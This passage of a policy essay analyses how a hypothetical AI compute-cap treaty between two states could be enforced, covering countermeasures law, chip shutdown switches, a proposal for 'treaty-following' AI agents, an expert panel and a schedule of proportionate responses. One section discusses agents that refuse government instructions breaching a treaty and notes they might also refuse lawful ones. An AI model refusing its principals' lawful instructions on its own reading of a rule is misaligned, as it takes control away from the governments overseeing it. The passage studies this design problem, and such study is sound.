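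MIRI's researchers considered leaving military action out of the treaty text, as similar agreements often do, but decided that an explicit threat would deter violations better. They may be right about the politics, but the legally safer choice is to authorise specific measures short of force and refer anything stronger to the Security Council, though any permanent member could veto action there.

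### Enforcement through chips and AI agents

Some proposals would build the response into the technology. The MIRI draft mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large chip clusters, and chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Expiring approvals fit the law of countermeasures better than a permanent shutdown does, because A could renew them once B complied. With either design, a false alarm could cut off hospitals and banks that use the same chips, and a hacker might find a way to trigger a shutdown.

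*Treaty-Following AI*, an Institute for Law & AI article, proposes AI agents that follow their users' instructions except when an action would violate a chosen treaty. Such agents would make a government's promise partly self-enforcing. If an official in B told one to start a run of 3 x 10^27 operations, it would refuse. The article suggests that states treat the agents' actions as their own under the ILC Articles, and that the agents could interpret treaties under the Vienna Convention or under special rules. It does not address agents used by private companies, which do most large-scale training. B would also have to prove that it was not using unrestricted agents as well.

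These agents could make it harder to respond to a breach. A's agents might refuse to cancel B's inspections even when A could lawfully cancel them as a countermeasure. If the agents could decide that B had broken the treaty, A's government would have handed them one of its most dangerous decisions. The treaty would have to specify whose finding of a breach the agents must accept, such as a neutral panel's.

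Other proposals concern countries that do not join. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter superintelligence projects elsewhere. On the forum LessWrong, eva b and co-authors propose an agreement among middle powers to deter any state, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. A state that has not joined a treaty does not breach it by training a large model, so the coalition would probably have to rely on retorsion, such as refusing to sell chips where trade agreements allow it. A superpower could also pressure the members one at a time.

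### Clauses for the example agreement

A and B should replace the promise not to "let" companies exceed the cap with a rule that each state is responsible for any run on its territory that exceeds it. A would then no longer have to prove what B's government knew. On the earlier figures, this would raise A's chance of being legally right from 56% to 70%. The drawback is that each government would be responsible even when a company had deceived it.

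The treaty should also create a panel of three experts, one chosen by each state and a chair chosen in advance. If a state failed to name its expert within three days, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration would choose one. The panel would have to report within ten days of an inspection, or of a refusal to allow one. If it found a violation more likely than not, A could take limited measures, which would remain lawful even if the finding later proved wrong. Suspending the cap would require clear and convincing evidence. Protecting A from a mistaken finding would move some of the risk of error to an innocent B, which would also have to open sensitive sites on mere suspicion.

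**Size.** A schedule of permitted responses would spare A from having to guess what is proportionate.

| B's breach | What A may do |
|---|---|
| A late declaration | Delay its next declaration by the same number of days |
| A run up to 5% over the cap | Withhold one declaration |
| Refusing an inspection | Refuse one at a comparable site |
| A run more than 5% over the cap | Refuse six of B's 12 inspections a year, and suspend the cap if B has not remedied the breach after 90 days |

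A schedule also lets a party judge in advance whether a violation is worthwhile. If B wants a slightly larger model and does not mind missing one of A's declarations, it can choose to overrun the limit by 5%. The treaty should therefore treat a second overrun within two years as a serious one.

The MIRI draft's deadlines would suit the example agreement. If A complained on day 30 of B's 90-day run, B would have to explain itself by day 35 and admit inspectors by day 36. The panel would report by day 46. To keep B from finishing the run, the treaty should require it to pause the suspected cluster from day 36 until the report. The run would pause at 1.2 x 10^27 operations. If B kept training, A could act on that refusal at once.

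Pausing 965,000 chips for ten days would cost about $460 million at $2 per chip per hour. A should have to pay that sum if the panel cleared B. If A had a 30% chance of being wrong, its expected payment would be about $140 million, which is enough to discourage careless complaints but probably not serious ones. A poorer state might be unable to take that risk, so a treaty with more parties would need a shared fund.

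To keep each state's response reversible, the treaty should forbid either state to exceed the cap as a countermeasure. While A refused inspections, it would have to keep the cable taps at its data centres running under a neutral state's supervision and hand over the records afterwards. Each measure would lapse after 90 days unless the panel renewed it. If A suspended the cap, it would have to train any model above the cap under the same supervision and could not publish the weights.

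These limits remove A's strongest threat, and B might keep its oversized model for months while A stayed under the cap. A might accept that in return for knowing that B could not use a false accusation to justify an oversized model of its own. The 90-day limit also gives B a reason to stall, so the panel should renew any measure automatically if B has refused to cooperate.

Each state should be able to withdraw to protect its supreme interests on 12 months' notice, or three months' notice if the panel has found a serious breach. This would give a state a lawful way out if inspectors found nothing but its intelligence service still believed that another state was hiding a training run. If three months' notice were always enough, a state could assemble a cluster during the notice period and finish a 90-day training run three months after leaving. The longer period would make some governments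 less willing to join, because a state that feared it was falling behind would have to stay under the cap for another year.

A and B should agree to use these procedures before any other response, but only while the procedures work. If the panel missed its deadline, the general rules on countermeasures and material breach should apply again. Otherwise A could be stuck, like a WTO member whose opponent has appealed to a body that cannot hear the case. A state that preferred to act alone would then have a reason to delay the panel, so only a state that had met its own deadlines should be able to rely on this clause.
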